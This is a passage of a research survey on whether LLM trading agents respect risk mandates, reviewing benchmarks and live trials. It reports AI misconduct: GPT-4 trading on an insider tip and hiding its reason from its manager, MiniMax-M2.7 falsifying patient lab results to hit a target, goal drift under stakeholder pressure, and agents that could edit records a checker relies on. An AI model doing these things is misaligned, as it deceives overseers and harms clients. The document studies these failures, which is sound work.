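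The list of available assets may have contributed to the breaches. Of the 98 assets, 53 are shares or cryptocurrencies and 19 are bonds or cash. An equal split across all 98 would put about 54% of the account in shares and cryptocurrencies and 19% in bonds and cash, which breaks both conservative limits and narrowly misses the balanced minimum. The models held 73 assets on average, so they may have partly copied the makeup of the list. Moving 21% of the money from shares and cryptocurrencies into bonds and cash would make an equal split meet the conservative mandate. Across all profiles, the models' portfolios differed from an equal split by about 31% of the money, but the models didn't make the changes the mandate required.

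Difficulty with the arithmetic is a less likely explanation. In a separate set of questions, Zhao, Chen and Su gave the ten models a formula and asked for the largest position that a drawdown limit allowed, and eight scored above 0.94 out of 1. But the prompt that set the percentages didn't include the limits, so the breaches can't show whether the models would have disobeyed limits included in that prompt. The cause would matter little to a client. An agent built from several steps can lose an instruction between them, even if each step does what its own prompt asks.

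### Drawdowns in calm and stressed markets

All 30 portfolios stayed within their drawdown limits in 2024, including the conservative ones that broke their exposure limits. This is weak evidence of the models' caution, because the six simple strategies that PortBench used for comparison also had drawdowns below 10% that year without taking the client into account.

In the stress periods, all ten models exceeded the conservative drawdown limit of 10% at least once. They failed 21 of 30 tests: three in 2015–16, nine in 2020 and nine in 2022. Many of the failures were narrow, and a 12% limit would have reduced the total to eight, with four models passing in all three periods. The largest drawdown under the conservative mandate was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 17.7% in 2020.

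Nine of the ten models passed all three periods under the balanced profile. The exception, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the smallest drawdown of any balanced portfolio in 2024 (6.6%) but the largest in 2020 (22.2%). All ten passed under the aggressive profile, but its 35% limit was a very weak test because no aggressive portfolio lost as much as 20%.

Simple strategies might have failed the conservative tests too. Zhao, Chen and Su report stress drawdowns only for the models, but a rough estimate is possible for 2020, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 34% in five weeks. The equally weighted portfolio has 44% in shares. If these fell as much as the index and everything else kept its value, it would lose 15% and fail the test. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds would also fail, losing about 20%, less any gain on the bonds.

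By the same estimate, an agent could obey the mandate's exposure cap and still exceed the drawdown tolerance. A portfolio at the conservative cap, with 40% in shares, would lose 0.40 × 34%, or 13.6%. To keep the loss within 10%, it could hold at most 29% in shares, unless it sold during the fall. A principal who cares most about the drawdown should set a lower cap or tell the agent which limit takes priority.

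The conservative tests could be passed, though. Qwen3.7-Max passed in 2020 with a drawdown of 6.3%, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite passed in 2022 with one of 8.3%, but each failed in the other year. PortBench's minimum-variance strategy, which is designed to minimize volatility, would probably have passed in 2024, when its volatility was only 1.3%. But it lost 0.8% that year, while all ten conservative model portfolios made money.

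The models may also have recognized what was coming, because their training data probably included accounts of the 2020 crash and the 2022 decline. No real agent has that advantage, so the conservative failures are harder to excuse. The next section covers longer simulations, which show in more detail how agents react as losses build up.

### Many holdings, one shared risk

Like the ten chip makers in the first section, PortBench's portfolios were less diversified than they looked. Allowing for the holdings' unequal sizes, the average PortBench portfolio was about as spread out as one with 48 equal holdings, but this figure ignores the correlations between them. The general formula for the variance of a portfolio includes them:

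variance = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of the account in asset i, σᵢ is that asset's volatility and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between assets i and j. The second sum runs over every pair. Adding holdings shrinks the first sum, but it doesn't shrink the second if the new assets move with the old ones.

Zhao, Chen and Su tested how much the models' choice of weights added to this risk. For each of the 330 allocations from 2024, they kept the model's chosen assets and the total in each asset class, but divided each class's money equally among its assets. This reduced estimated volatility in 271 cases, by an average of 8.5%. About three-quarters of the difference in variance came from assets in the same class moving together. The models had put extra money into holdings that were likely to fall at the same time, even though their prompts contained the correlations.

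One balanced portfolio run by Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro held 82 assets in November 2024. Broadcom and Nvidia, two chip makers with a correlation of 0.77, added more to its risk than any other pair. Nvidia also had a correlation of 0.89 with a technology fund in the portfolio.

The effect was modest, since an 8.5% reduction would lower a volatility of 12% to about 11%. The reduction was larger for clients who had accepted more risk, at 14.4% for aggressive portfolios, 9.6% for balanced ones and only 1.6% for conservative ones. For three of the ten models, equal weights would have made the conservative portfolios more volatile. None of this breached the mandate, which didn't mention correlation. The conservative clients' main problem was the total amount in risky assets, not how the models divided it.

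### Ranked trading rules

LiveMACE, the month-long simulation described in the first section, tests obedience more directly because the agents could see the full list of rules whenever they traded. Zhao and colleagues (a different team from PortBench's) ranked the rules in three tiers. System rules came first, such as a maximum leverage of 5 to 1 and a maximum order size of 20% of the account. The client's hard limits came second, including the 15% cap on any one asset and a minimum of 10% in cash, and six softer wishes came third.

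Software was supposed to reject orders that broke the system rules on leverage and order size, so we can learn little about the models from their compliance with those rules. It did not block orders that broke the client's limits. The table shows how often each model passed every hard rule, including the system rules, and how well its trades satisfied the client's softer wishes on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column is the paper's combined score, which is the product of the two measures, divided by the hard-rule rate.

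| Model | Rounds that passed every hard rule | Score on softer wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.97 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 1.00 |

Qwen3-Max had the best score on the soft preferences and the worst record on the hard rules, even though its instructions gave the hard rules priority. But the soft score is lenient. It leaves out rounds without trades, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 even though its cash was outside the preferred range about 81 times per 100 decisions.

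The client's wishes may have made breaches more likely. The client wanted 30% to 70% of holdings in cryptocurrencies that run smart contracts, naming Ether and SOL as examples, but the hard cap allowed at most 15% in each. If "holdings" means the whole account, an agent can satisfy both rules with these two coins only by holding exactly 15% of each. If "holdings" excludes cash, an even split requires about 13% of each. Either way, the agent ends up so close to the cap that an ordinary price rise can cause a breach. The breaches of the cap that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail all involve these two coins.

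On the first day, Qwen3-Max bought $1,500 of Ether in a $10,000 account, exactly the 15% limit for one holding. The price then rose, taking the holding to 15.7%. Qwen3-Max attributed the excess to the price rise, noted that the rules didn't cover this case, and planned to trim the holding to exactly 15%. In the same round, it tried to buy $1,512 of SOL when it already had $1,284, which would have brought that holding to almost 28%. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in May. It calculated that SOL was 13.7% of the account and that buying another $600 would keep it below 15%, but the purchase took it to 19.4%.

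The pass rates don't separate such mistakes from less serious cases. Qwen3-Max's SOL order counted as a violation although the account's records contain no such trade. In another round, DeepSeek-V3.2 found that cash had fallen to 9.92% and Ether had reached 15.06%. It fixed both problems by selling $60 of Ether. The round still counted as a failure because the portfolio was in breach when the round began. An agent that promptly repairs a small breach caused by price movements is much closer to honoring its mandate than one that nearly doubles a position beyond the cap.

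DeepSeek-V3.2 also made trades to fix breaches that didn't exist. In April it reported that Ether and SOL were both over 15% and sold some of each, although the checking program found no violation. The trades did little harm, but an agent that is wrong about its holdings can't reliably keep to a limit, even if it reasons carefully about the rules.

### Detecting and repairing a breach

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested breach detection as a separate skill. Nine models were given invented portfolios with written mandates and had to say which limits each portfolio satisfied. In another task, they had to propose trades that would bring a portfolio back within its limits at low cost. In a third, they had to find the best portfolio that a set of limits allowed.

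The models did the tasks first without any financial tools, then with written procedures and calculation programs that had already been tested. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for eight of the models. It leaves out Phi-4, which scored zero throughout, mostly because it ran out of turns.

| Task | Without tools | With procedures and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a portfolio against its limits | 0.60 | 0.78 |
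| Repairing a breach | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Building the best portfolio within limits | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Identifying a portfolio's main risks | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The score combines the verdict on the whole mandate with the accuracy of the verdict on each limit, and answers in the wrong format lose points, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the models found 60% of the breaches. The models were usually better at checking a limit than at repairing a breach, which requires working out what the portfolio will look like after several trades. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max made mistakes in the same kind of calculation in LiveMACE.

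The very low score for identifying risks matters for portfolios like the one with ten chip makers, which stayed within its numerical limits. The supplied programs helped a lot with this task, but the average score remained low.

Asking the models to write their own procedures before starting raised the score for checking limits only from 0.60 to 0.65. In early trials, Bek and colleagues had noticed that models often identified the right calculation but garbled long lists of numbers when passing them to a program, so their tools sent the exact figures directly. In a second agent system, the same procedures and programs raised the average score across all risk-management tasks from 0.33 to 0.79, so the surrounding software affects the result considerably.

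These scores measure whether an agent can find a breach when asked, not whether it would check its own portfolio before trading or stop if it found a problem. A principal could have a program do the checking instead, and a later section covers experiments that turn mandates into enforced limits.

### Ordered risk levels and assigned strategies

Simulated markets with many artificial investors can also measure how a model responds to a stated preference. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, described investors with different risk levels to a language model and checked whether its trades followed the same order. In a pilot study, a third of the pairs of neighboring risk levels were in the wrong order. Rewording a description without changing its meaning altered the trades by more than random variation in 44% of cases.

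The main experiment used two existing simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket, in which a language model reads an investor's profile and places orders. The researchers described five levels of risk sensitivity in text and ran each level ten times for investors who look for cheap shares, investors who follow price trends and investors who react to market mood. More sensitive investors should change their positions less, but in 6 of the 24 pairs of neighboring levels, the more sensitive investor changed them more.

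The overall trend was nevertheless in the right direction for every combination of simulator and investor. In five of the six, the rank correlation between risk sensitivity and trade size was between −0.67 and −0.98, where −1 is a perfect ordering. In the sixth it was −0.30, too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that natural language is inherently unsuitable for expressing a continuous trait such as risk sensitivity. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a large change in the stated risk level usually moves behavior in the right direction, but a small one may not. Their own system's trade sizes were in the right order across all risk levels, but it calculates them from a numerical risk setting, so the ordering came from a formula rather than a model's reading of the instruction.

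The portfolios in PortBench followed the intended order of risk more consistently. Moving up one step, from conservative to balanced or from balanced to aggressive, raised the volatility of a model's portfolio in 2024 in 18 of 20 cases. In the stress periods, a model's conservative portfolio had a smaller drawdown than its aggressive one in 25 of 30 cases. Even so, the conservative portfolios took much more risk than their mandates allowed.

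Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) gives further evidence that agents can follow instructions in a market. In its simulated stock market, language-model agents received roles such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker (a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell), and they followed their strategies closely. This counts in the models' favor, because a risk mandate also requires an agent to keep acting on the same instruction as prices change. But a strategy mainly determines which trades an agent looks for, whereas a risk mandate limits how much it may hold, so a value investor could put the whole account into one underpriced share and still be following its strategy.

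## Simulations of long runs and pressure

An agent that respects its mandate in the first month may drift from it by the twelfth, especially if losses mount or other people press it to do something else. Some models in the gambling experiments escalated within a single short game, but managing a portfolio can take hundreds of decisions.

To test for drift, researchers keep the instruction fixed, add a competing goal or bad news, and compare the agent's late actions with its early ones, or with those of an agent under no pressure. But an agent can change its behavior without drifting. If stock volatility doubles and nothing else changes, the moderate investor's share in stocks falls from 42% to about 10% under the formula in the first section. To follow the same mandate, the agent should sell about three-quarters of its stocks, and it takes too much risk if it keeps 42%.

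An agent can also lose its instructions during a long run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software may delete or shorten older messages. If this removes a 10% cap on single stocks, the agent may exceed the cap without having drifted. Experimenters can rule this out by checking that the mandate appears in every prompt.

### Two goals at a simulated trading firm

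Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The goal was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the model received new prices and could buy and sell shares. The stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the model could not pursue both. Neither goal is a risk limit, so the results concern models' ability to keep to an instruction in general.

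The pressure came from news articles about more successful competitors, unrelated technical questions, and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and employees. Once a model moved away from its goal, it also received articles praising the new direction. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. The most effective ones appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example with the argument that higher profits would help pension funds.

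The researchers ran each model with and without pressure, and recorded how much of its available money it invested in stocks that suited its goal. The drift score is

drift = share invested in suitable stocks without pressure − share under pressure

A model that invests 80% in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. If the share rises under pressure, the score is 0.

When the prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6 after 30 quarters, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. When the goal was to minimize emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and told the model to ignore emissions completely. This wording and a similar version for emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

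A second test required the models to maximize profit until the firm's assets passed a set value, then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, although it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

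All the models were worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at avoiding buying them. An agent told to reduce risk could fail in the same way, by putting new money into bonds while keeping all its risky shares.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one word or word fragment. Drift was much lower, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain it. Next they kept the original messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these replies a model had in its record, the worse it pursued its goal afterward. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, an agent that has taken slightly too much risk for ten months would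 tend to continue because its record is full of examples of doing so.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025 and a strongly worded prompt. They scored the portfolio in each quarter separately:

drift = ½ − ½ × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money

A portfolio with 80% in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones scores ½ − ½ × 0.6 = 0.2. The earlier score accumulated over the run, but this one returns to 0 as soon as the agent corrects its holdings. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all scored at or near 0 throughout 30 quarters under pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted.

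The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-quarter run by GPT-4o mini and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally continued the drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

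The researchers also gave the models a trading record in which GPT-4o mini had switched goals after 32 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. A principal could create this situation by upgrading to a better model while keeping the old model's trading history. Giving the new model only the mandate and the current holdings might be safer, but the researchers did not test that.

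Some of the measured drift may come from ambiguous instructions. The original prompt did not make clear that the model's budget included the stocks it already held. When Menon and colleagues stated this explicitly, GPT-5 mini went from partial to consistent compliance, but most other models improved slightly or not at all.

The pressure messages are ambiguous too. In one, a pension fund trustee complains of a $12 million shortfall and warns that the fund will leave unless the firm returns to traditional investment criteria. The trustee represents people whose money is at stake, so a human manager would take the complaint seriously, but should refer it to whoever sets the firm's policy before changing the portfolio. A model that gives the complaint some weight is not clearly ignoring its principal, at least when its prompt only states a goal. The high scores under the plain prompt are therefore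 weaker evidence of disobedience than the failures under the stronger one.

Sticking to an old pattern is also a problem when the principal changes the instruction. In another test, the models pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the prompt to make reducing emissions the goal, without a message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude with extended reasoning usually switched. A principal who moves a risk slider from 4 to 2 may be making the same kind of unannounced change.

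Whether a model kept to its system prompt when a user's message contradicted it did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3 mostly kept to the prompt, although it had drifted in several other tests. Gemini had switched goals reliably when the prompt changed, but in these conflicts it mostly followed the user.

The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, models had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill the patients were. Most models recovered much better from an inherited record there than at the trading firm, so the trading scores may not carry over to a real brokerage account either.

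### Breaking rules to meet a target

A profit target creates a different kind of pressure when the agent can reach it only by breaking a rule. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, GPT-4 traded shares for a simulated firm whose managers wanted better results. It usually traded on a tip about an unannounced merger, although it knew management disapproved of insider trading. It then usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is long out of date and the test used a single scenario.

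Later tests cover more situations and show large differences between models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 40 tasks, each with a rule and a performance target. In one medical task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the 25 other patients and described this as correcting data errors.

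Each task had two versions. One required the agent to reach the target, and the other only presented the target as desirable. A panel of language models judged whether the agent had broken the rules intentionally. The table shows the share of runs in which the panel judged that it had.

| Model | Target desirable | Target required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% |
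| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Eight of the 12 models broke the rules more often when the target was required, but most models broke them in at least a quarter of runs even when it was only desirable. Models often judged their own runs to be unethical when the researchers asked them afterward, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the violations. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors, as the violation rate rose in four model families and fell in five.

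Only four of the 40 tasks concern finance, and they test whether an agent will commit fraud for profit. With two versions of each task, a model has eight finance runs, so one violation changes its finance rate by 12.5 percentage points. The overall rates are therefore weak evidence about financial agents, and they don't measure whether an agent stays within a client's risk limit.

The benchmark does point to a danger for investors who rely on software to enforce their risk limits, because an agent that can alter the data the software checks could evade those limits. Some tasks included checks with deliberate gaps, such as a program that confirmed that a safety log existed but not that it was accurate. Similarly, a trading agent that can edit its own account records could make a 25% holding look like 9%.

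### A consistency score under enforced limits

Two other studies do involve financial risk limits. Software enforced the limits in both, so the only evidence of the models' own compliance is what they proposed.

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, had models manage $1 million in a simulation of the year to June 2026, with a decision every two weeks. After each decision, their software calculates a consistency score from four equally weighted parts, each between 0 and 1:

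C = ¼ × [(1 − style drift) + turnover consistency + signal adherence + mandate alignment]

The agent's consistency score is the average of four parts. One is based on style drift, a change in the kind of portfolio the agent holds. The others measure how steady its trading is (turnover), how closely its trades follow its market signals, and how well its portfolio fits the mandate. An agent with no style drift gets 1 for that part. If it also scores 0.9 for turnover, 0.5 for signals and 0.3 for the mandate, its consistency score is ¼ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.675. Because this is below 0.7, the software warns the agent and halves the largest change it may make to any one holding.

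The equal weights make this score poor at detecting breaches of a mandate. An agent that scores 0 on mandate alignment and perfectly on everything else gets 0.75 overall, which triggers no warning. The tighter limit on changes could also slow the sales needed to repair a breach.

Style drift was close to zero for all the models in the year-long test. Qu and Chen also ran thirteen versions of their system, most of them with some components removed, and found no breaches of the limits in any of them. This is expected, because software adjusts each proposed portfolio to fit the limits before any trading. The agents also had few losses to recover, in a year when a fund tracking large American companies rose by 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak.

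The study's discipline score is more informative, because it is based on the agents' proposals before the software corrects them. Half of the score is the share of decisions that already met the limits, and the other half is higher when the software makes fewer corrections. When a single agent ran the whole process, scores ranged from 0.42 for GPT-5 mini to 0.64 for DeepSeek V3.1, so these agents depended on the software to stay within their limits. Scores were higher when several specialized agents followed a fixed procedure, but Qu and Chen caution against comparing the two arrangements directly, because risk approval works differently in each.

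Enforced caps can hide a decline in an agent's judgment. When the researchers removed most of the system's tools for analysis and learning, the agent did about half as much analysis and proposed larger trades than any other version. The final portfolios were no more concentrated than before because the caps reduced the proposed trades.

The agents' portfolios often didn't match their written analysis. In the year-long test, 58% of proposed trades went in the direction that market signals supported. But a separate model that judged whether each portfolio followed from the agent's own analysis gave an average score of 0.28 out of 1. In one case, the agent recommended holding less Tesla stock, but Tesla's share of the portfolio rose by 1.7 percentage points. The software caused some of these mismatches by reshaping portfolios after the agents had decided. Even so, a principal can't take an agent's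 statement that it is reducing risk as evidence that the portfolio has become safer.

Some apparent changes of strategy were technical failures. In a four-week trial with simulated money at a real broker, Gemini 3.5 Flash made no trades on 9 of 18 days and MiniMax-M3 made none on 8. Both traded on the first day and then stopped for three days, which looked like growing caution. The records showed that Gemini had run out of permitted tool calls before submitting a portfolio and MiniMax had submitted its decisions in the wrong format, so the software left their accounts unchanged. After the researchers improved how the software handled such failures, both models traded on all six remaining days.

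Within the fixed procedure, Qwen3-235B never completed more than 10 of the 26 decisions in the year-long test, because it kept calling the same tools until it reached its 32,000-token context limit.

### Exposure and plans as losses grew

In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) put models under more financial strain. In a simulator called TradeArena, five models made 52 weekly decisions about an index of large American companies, Bitcoin and Ether. Software called the risk layer cut any position that exceeded its limits. Each model ran the year three times, each time with different information about these cuts, and lost between 12.5% and 31.2%.

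As their losses grew, the models reduced their intended exposure, which is the combined size of their target positions. It was lower at the end of the year than at the start in all 15 runs, and in one GPT-5.5 run it fell from about 142% of the account to 90%. This is the opposite of loss chasing, although averaging over several weeks could hide a brief increase after a particular loss. The decline doesn't prove that the models became more cautious, because falling prices may have given them a good reason to hold less.

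The models were much less careful about correlated positions. In a second test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 40 hourly decisions about 51 American stocks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two classes of shares with a correlation of 0.994. GPT-5.5 proposed positions in the two totaling 160% of the account, mostly because each had been rising. The risk layer reduced the total to 9.5%. Gemini proposed putting 100% into the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, which have a correlation of 0.924, and the layer reduced this to 8%. The models' explanations rarely mentioned diversification.

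The software layer stopped these positions because they were large, not because they were correlated. The rules Xue describes include an 8% cap on each stock and a limit on turnover, but would still have allowed 8% in each class of Alphabet shares, or 16% in one company. The number of cuts is a poor measure of recklessness, because the layer made 2,040 for a simple strategy of buying equal amounts of every stock and holding them, compared with 2,924 for GPT-5.5 and 1,200 for Gemini.

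Xue also looked for warning signs in the models' written plans. A program converted each plan into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar plans, and used them to measure how varied the plans were before 80 drawdowns in eight runs. The plans were less varied than normal before 85% or 97.5% of the drawdowns, depending on how the program converted the text. When the models gave only their target positions, the positions narrowed before drawdowns for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not for Gemini.

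This is weak evidence that plans can predict failure. Each 52-week run had an average of ten drawdowns, and the analysis examined the four weeks before each one, so these periods must either overlap or take up most of the year. Prices are often already falling in the weeks before an account reaches its low point, so the models may have been writing about the fall, which would be a response to new information rather than drift.

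### True, false and hidden risk reports

After the risk layer cut or blocked a position, the models usually reduced their intended exposure in the next decision. Gemini's fell the most, from 128% of the account to 80% on average, while the other models' fell by 17 to 28 percentage points. Some decline was likely anyway, because the layer tended to intervene when exposure was high. The layer still cut or blocked at least one position in 61% to 85% of the decisions that followed.

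Xue tested whether the risk reports caused the change by giving each model true reports in one run, invented reports in the same format in another, and no reports in a third. The table shows the gap between what each model proposed and what the layer approved near the end of the year, as a share of the account. A smaller gap means the model's proposals were closer to the limits.

| Model | Gap: true / invented / none | Return: true / invented / none |
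|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% / 52% / 52% | −23% / −31% / −31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% / 44% / 53% | −31% / −21% / −25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60% / 57% / 57% | −13% / −27% / −31% |
| GLM-5 | 55% / 55% / 59% | −31% / −31% / −29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% / 59% / 62% | −17% / −27% / −27% |

True reports clearly reduced the gap for Gemini and reduced it less for GPT-5.5 and Claude. They made almost no difference for GLM-5 compared with invented reports, and Kimi's gap was slightly larger with true reports. Intended exposure also fell in the runs without reports, so the reports can't explain all of the models' growing restraint.

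The returns are too noisy to rank the three conditions. A second Gemini run with true reports lost 20%, while the first lost 31%. That difference is bigger than the one between Gemini's original runs with true reports and with no reports. Its intended exposure near the end of the year was almost the same in both runs with true reports, at 61% and 64% of the account, so exposure is a steadier measure than return of how a model reacts to risk reports.

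In a final test, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude received false reports of severe and repeated risk violations, which their accounts contradicted. All three became more cautious. Near the end of the year, GPT-5.5's intended exposure was 3.5 percentage points lower than with true reports, Claude's was 10 points lower and Gemini's was 13.5 points lower. A faulty monitoring program, or an attacker who controls one, could therefore change how much risk an agent takes without altering its mandate. A false report that all is well could be more dangerous to a cautious principal, since it might lead the agent to take more risk.

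## Trading with live prices and real money

Live markets add problems that most simulators leave out, such as unfilled orders, accumulating fees, and software failures while positions are open. But in the best-known live trials, the organizers told models to maximize profit and stated no risk tolerance, so the results mainly show how much risk models take when profit is the goal, not whether they respect a user's limits. Most of the evidence on whether agents follow stated preferences comes from commercial agents whose users chose the settings.

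### Six models on Kalshi

Prediction Arena ran from January 12 to March 9, 2026, with then-current models. Zhang and colleagues told each model to act independently and maximize profit. The prompt also advised the models to trade only when they expected a gain, and to size each position according to their conviction, the timing, the risk and the money available. The software enforced the 15% cap on each market described in the first section, prohibited borrowing, and rejected any order the account could not pay for.

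All six models lost money on Kalshi. From February 9, they also traded with real money on Polymarket, another prediction exchange, where they could search every listed market instead of choosing from 29 fixed series.

| Model | Kalshi return | Largest drawdown on Kalshi | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 16.3% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
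| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 30.9% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 18.4% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 30.8% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

One figure in the table can't be right. GPT-5.2's account fell from $10,000 to $7,950, so its largest drawdown was at least 20.5%.

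Poor forecasts explain much of the loss. Weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, and the share of settled positions that made money ranged from 52% for Grok 4.20 to 15% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that forecasts badly will lose money even if it sizes every bet sensibly.

The sizes of the losses are better evidence about risk. A contract that settles the wrong way pays nothing, so the loss equals the stake. The largest settled loss of any model was $927.64, on a bet by Grok 4.20 outside the weather markets. The cap would have allowed about $1,500 on a $10,000 account. GPT-5.2's largest settled loss was $124.12, so far below the cap that the restraint was probably the model's own. However, the models sold more than half of their positions before settlement, and those may have been larger.

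As in the example of the ten chip makers, capping each position did not protect the accounts from simultaneous losses. On February 11, Grok 4.20's account fell 9%, from $10,195.81 to $9,278.80, in less than five and a half hours because several correlated positions settled against it. Claude Opus 4.5, which bet on more kinds of events, had its worst day on the same date but lost only 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues plan to add correlation checks.

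Trading rarely did not prevent large losses either. Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades of the six, but its bets were relatively large, and it had two of the three largest single-session losses, 5.8% and 6.6%, within four days.

Grok 4.20 had also traded on Kalshi for 23 days before the main trial, gaining 10.9% with a largest drawdown of 4.1%. A principal who had judged from those weeks how much risk the model would take would not have expected the 30.9% drawdown that followed.

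### Smaller losses on Polymarket

The average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but their other figures point to a smaller gap. The Kalshi accounts lost about 11% on average between February 14 and March 9, so the four-week figure is correct only if they lost another 13% in the five days before February 14.

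Even the smaller gap is large, and it has several possible explanations. The models may have found better markets when they could search for them, or Polymarket's prices may have been more favorable. The models may also have put less money at risk. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and Grok 4.20 made 18. An account that stays mostly in cash loses little, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much money was invested, so the result isn't good evidence that the models were more careful.

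Four newer models traded on Kalshi and Polymarket with simulated money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1% on Kalshi and 10.1% on Polymarket. Three days are too few to rank the models, but the contrast suggests that the markets available to a model can change how much risk it takes under the same general instructions.

### Did the models ignore the advice on risk?

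Wang and colleagues write that the models in Prediction Arena frequently ignored the prompt's guidance on risk and that only the hard-coded limits held. They cite Zhang and colleagues for this and offer no data of their own. They use Prediction Arena to argue for their own software-controlled trading layer.

The original paper doesn't establish the claim. Its main text describes the advice but doesn't report how often models followed it. The appendices list the markets, give the formula for valuing an account, break down results by category, and describe Grok 4.20's earlier run. They don't include the prompt or the number of times models departed from it.

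Violations of the advice, as the paper describes it, would also be hard to detect. The prompt set no maximum stake and suggested sizing bets by conviction, so a model that bets 9% of its account because it is very confident has followed the advice. The instruction to trade only when the expected profit is positive is easier to check, by comparing each model's estimated probability with the price it paid, but the paper reports no such comparison.

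Two details partly support Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues list large, concentrated bets in unfamiliar categories as a recurring failure, and they reworded the advice on bet size after watching models fail. Some of the models probably did size their bets badly, but that doesn't show that they often disregarded an instruction. The hard-coded limits held because software enforced them.

### Leverage in Alpha Arena

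Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, left the amount of risk almost entirely to the models. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures. These contracts follow an asset's price, never expire, and allow high leverage. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* states that the models' only goal was to maximize profit. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and its account details and could open or close a position, choosing the size and leverage itself. It also had to write an exit plan with a profit target and a stop-loss, a price at which software closes a losing position.

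Nof1 describes no cap on position size or leverage. In early runs, the models made many small trades and lost their gains to fees, so Nof1 introduced leverage, used its instructions to encourage fewer but larger positions, and tied the size of each position to the model's confidence.

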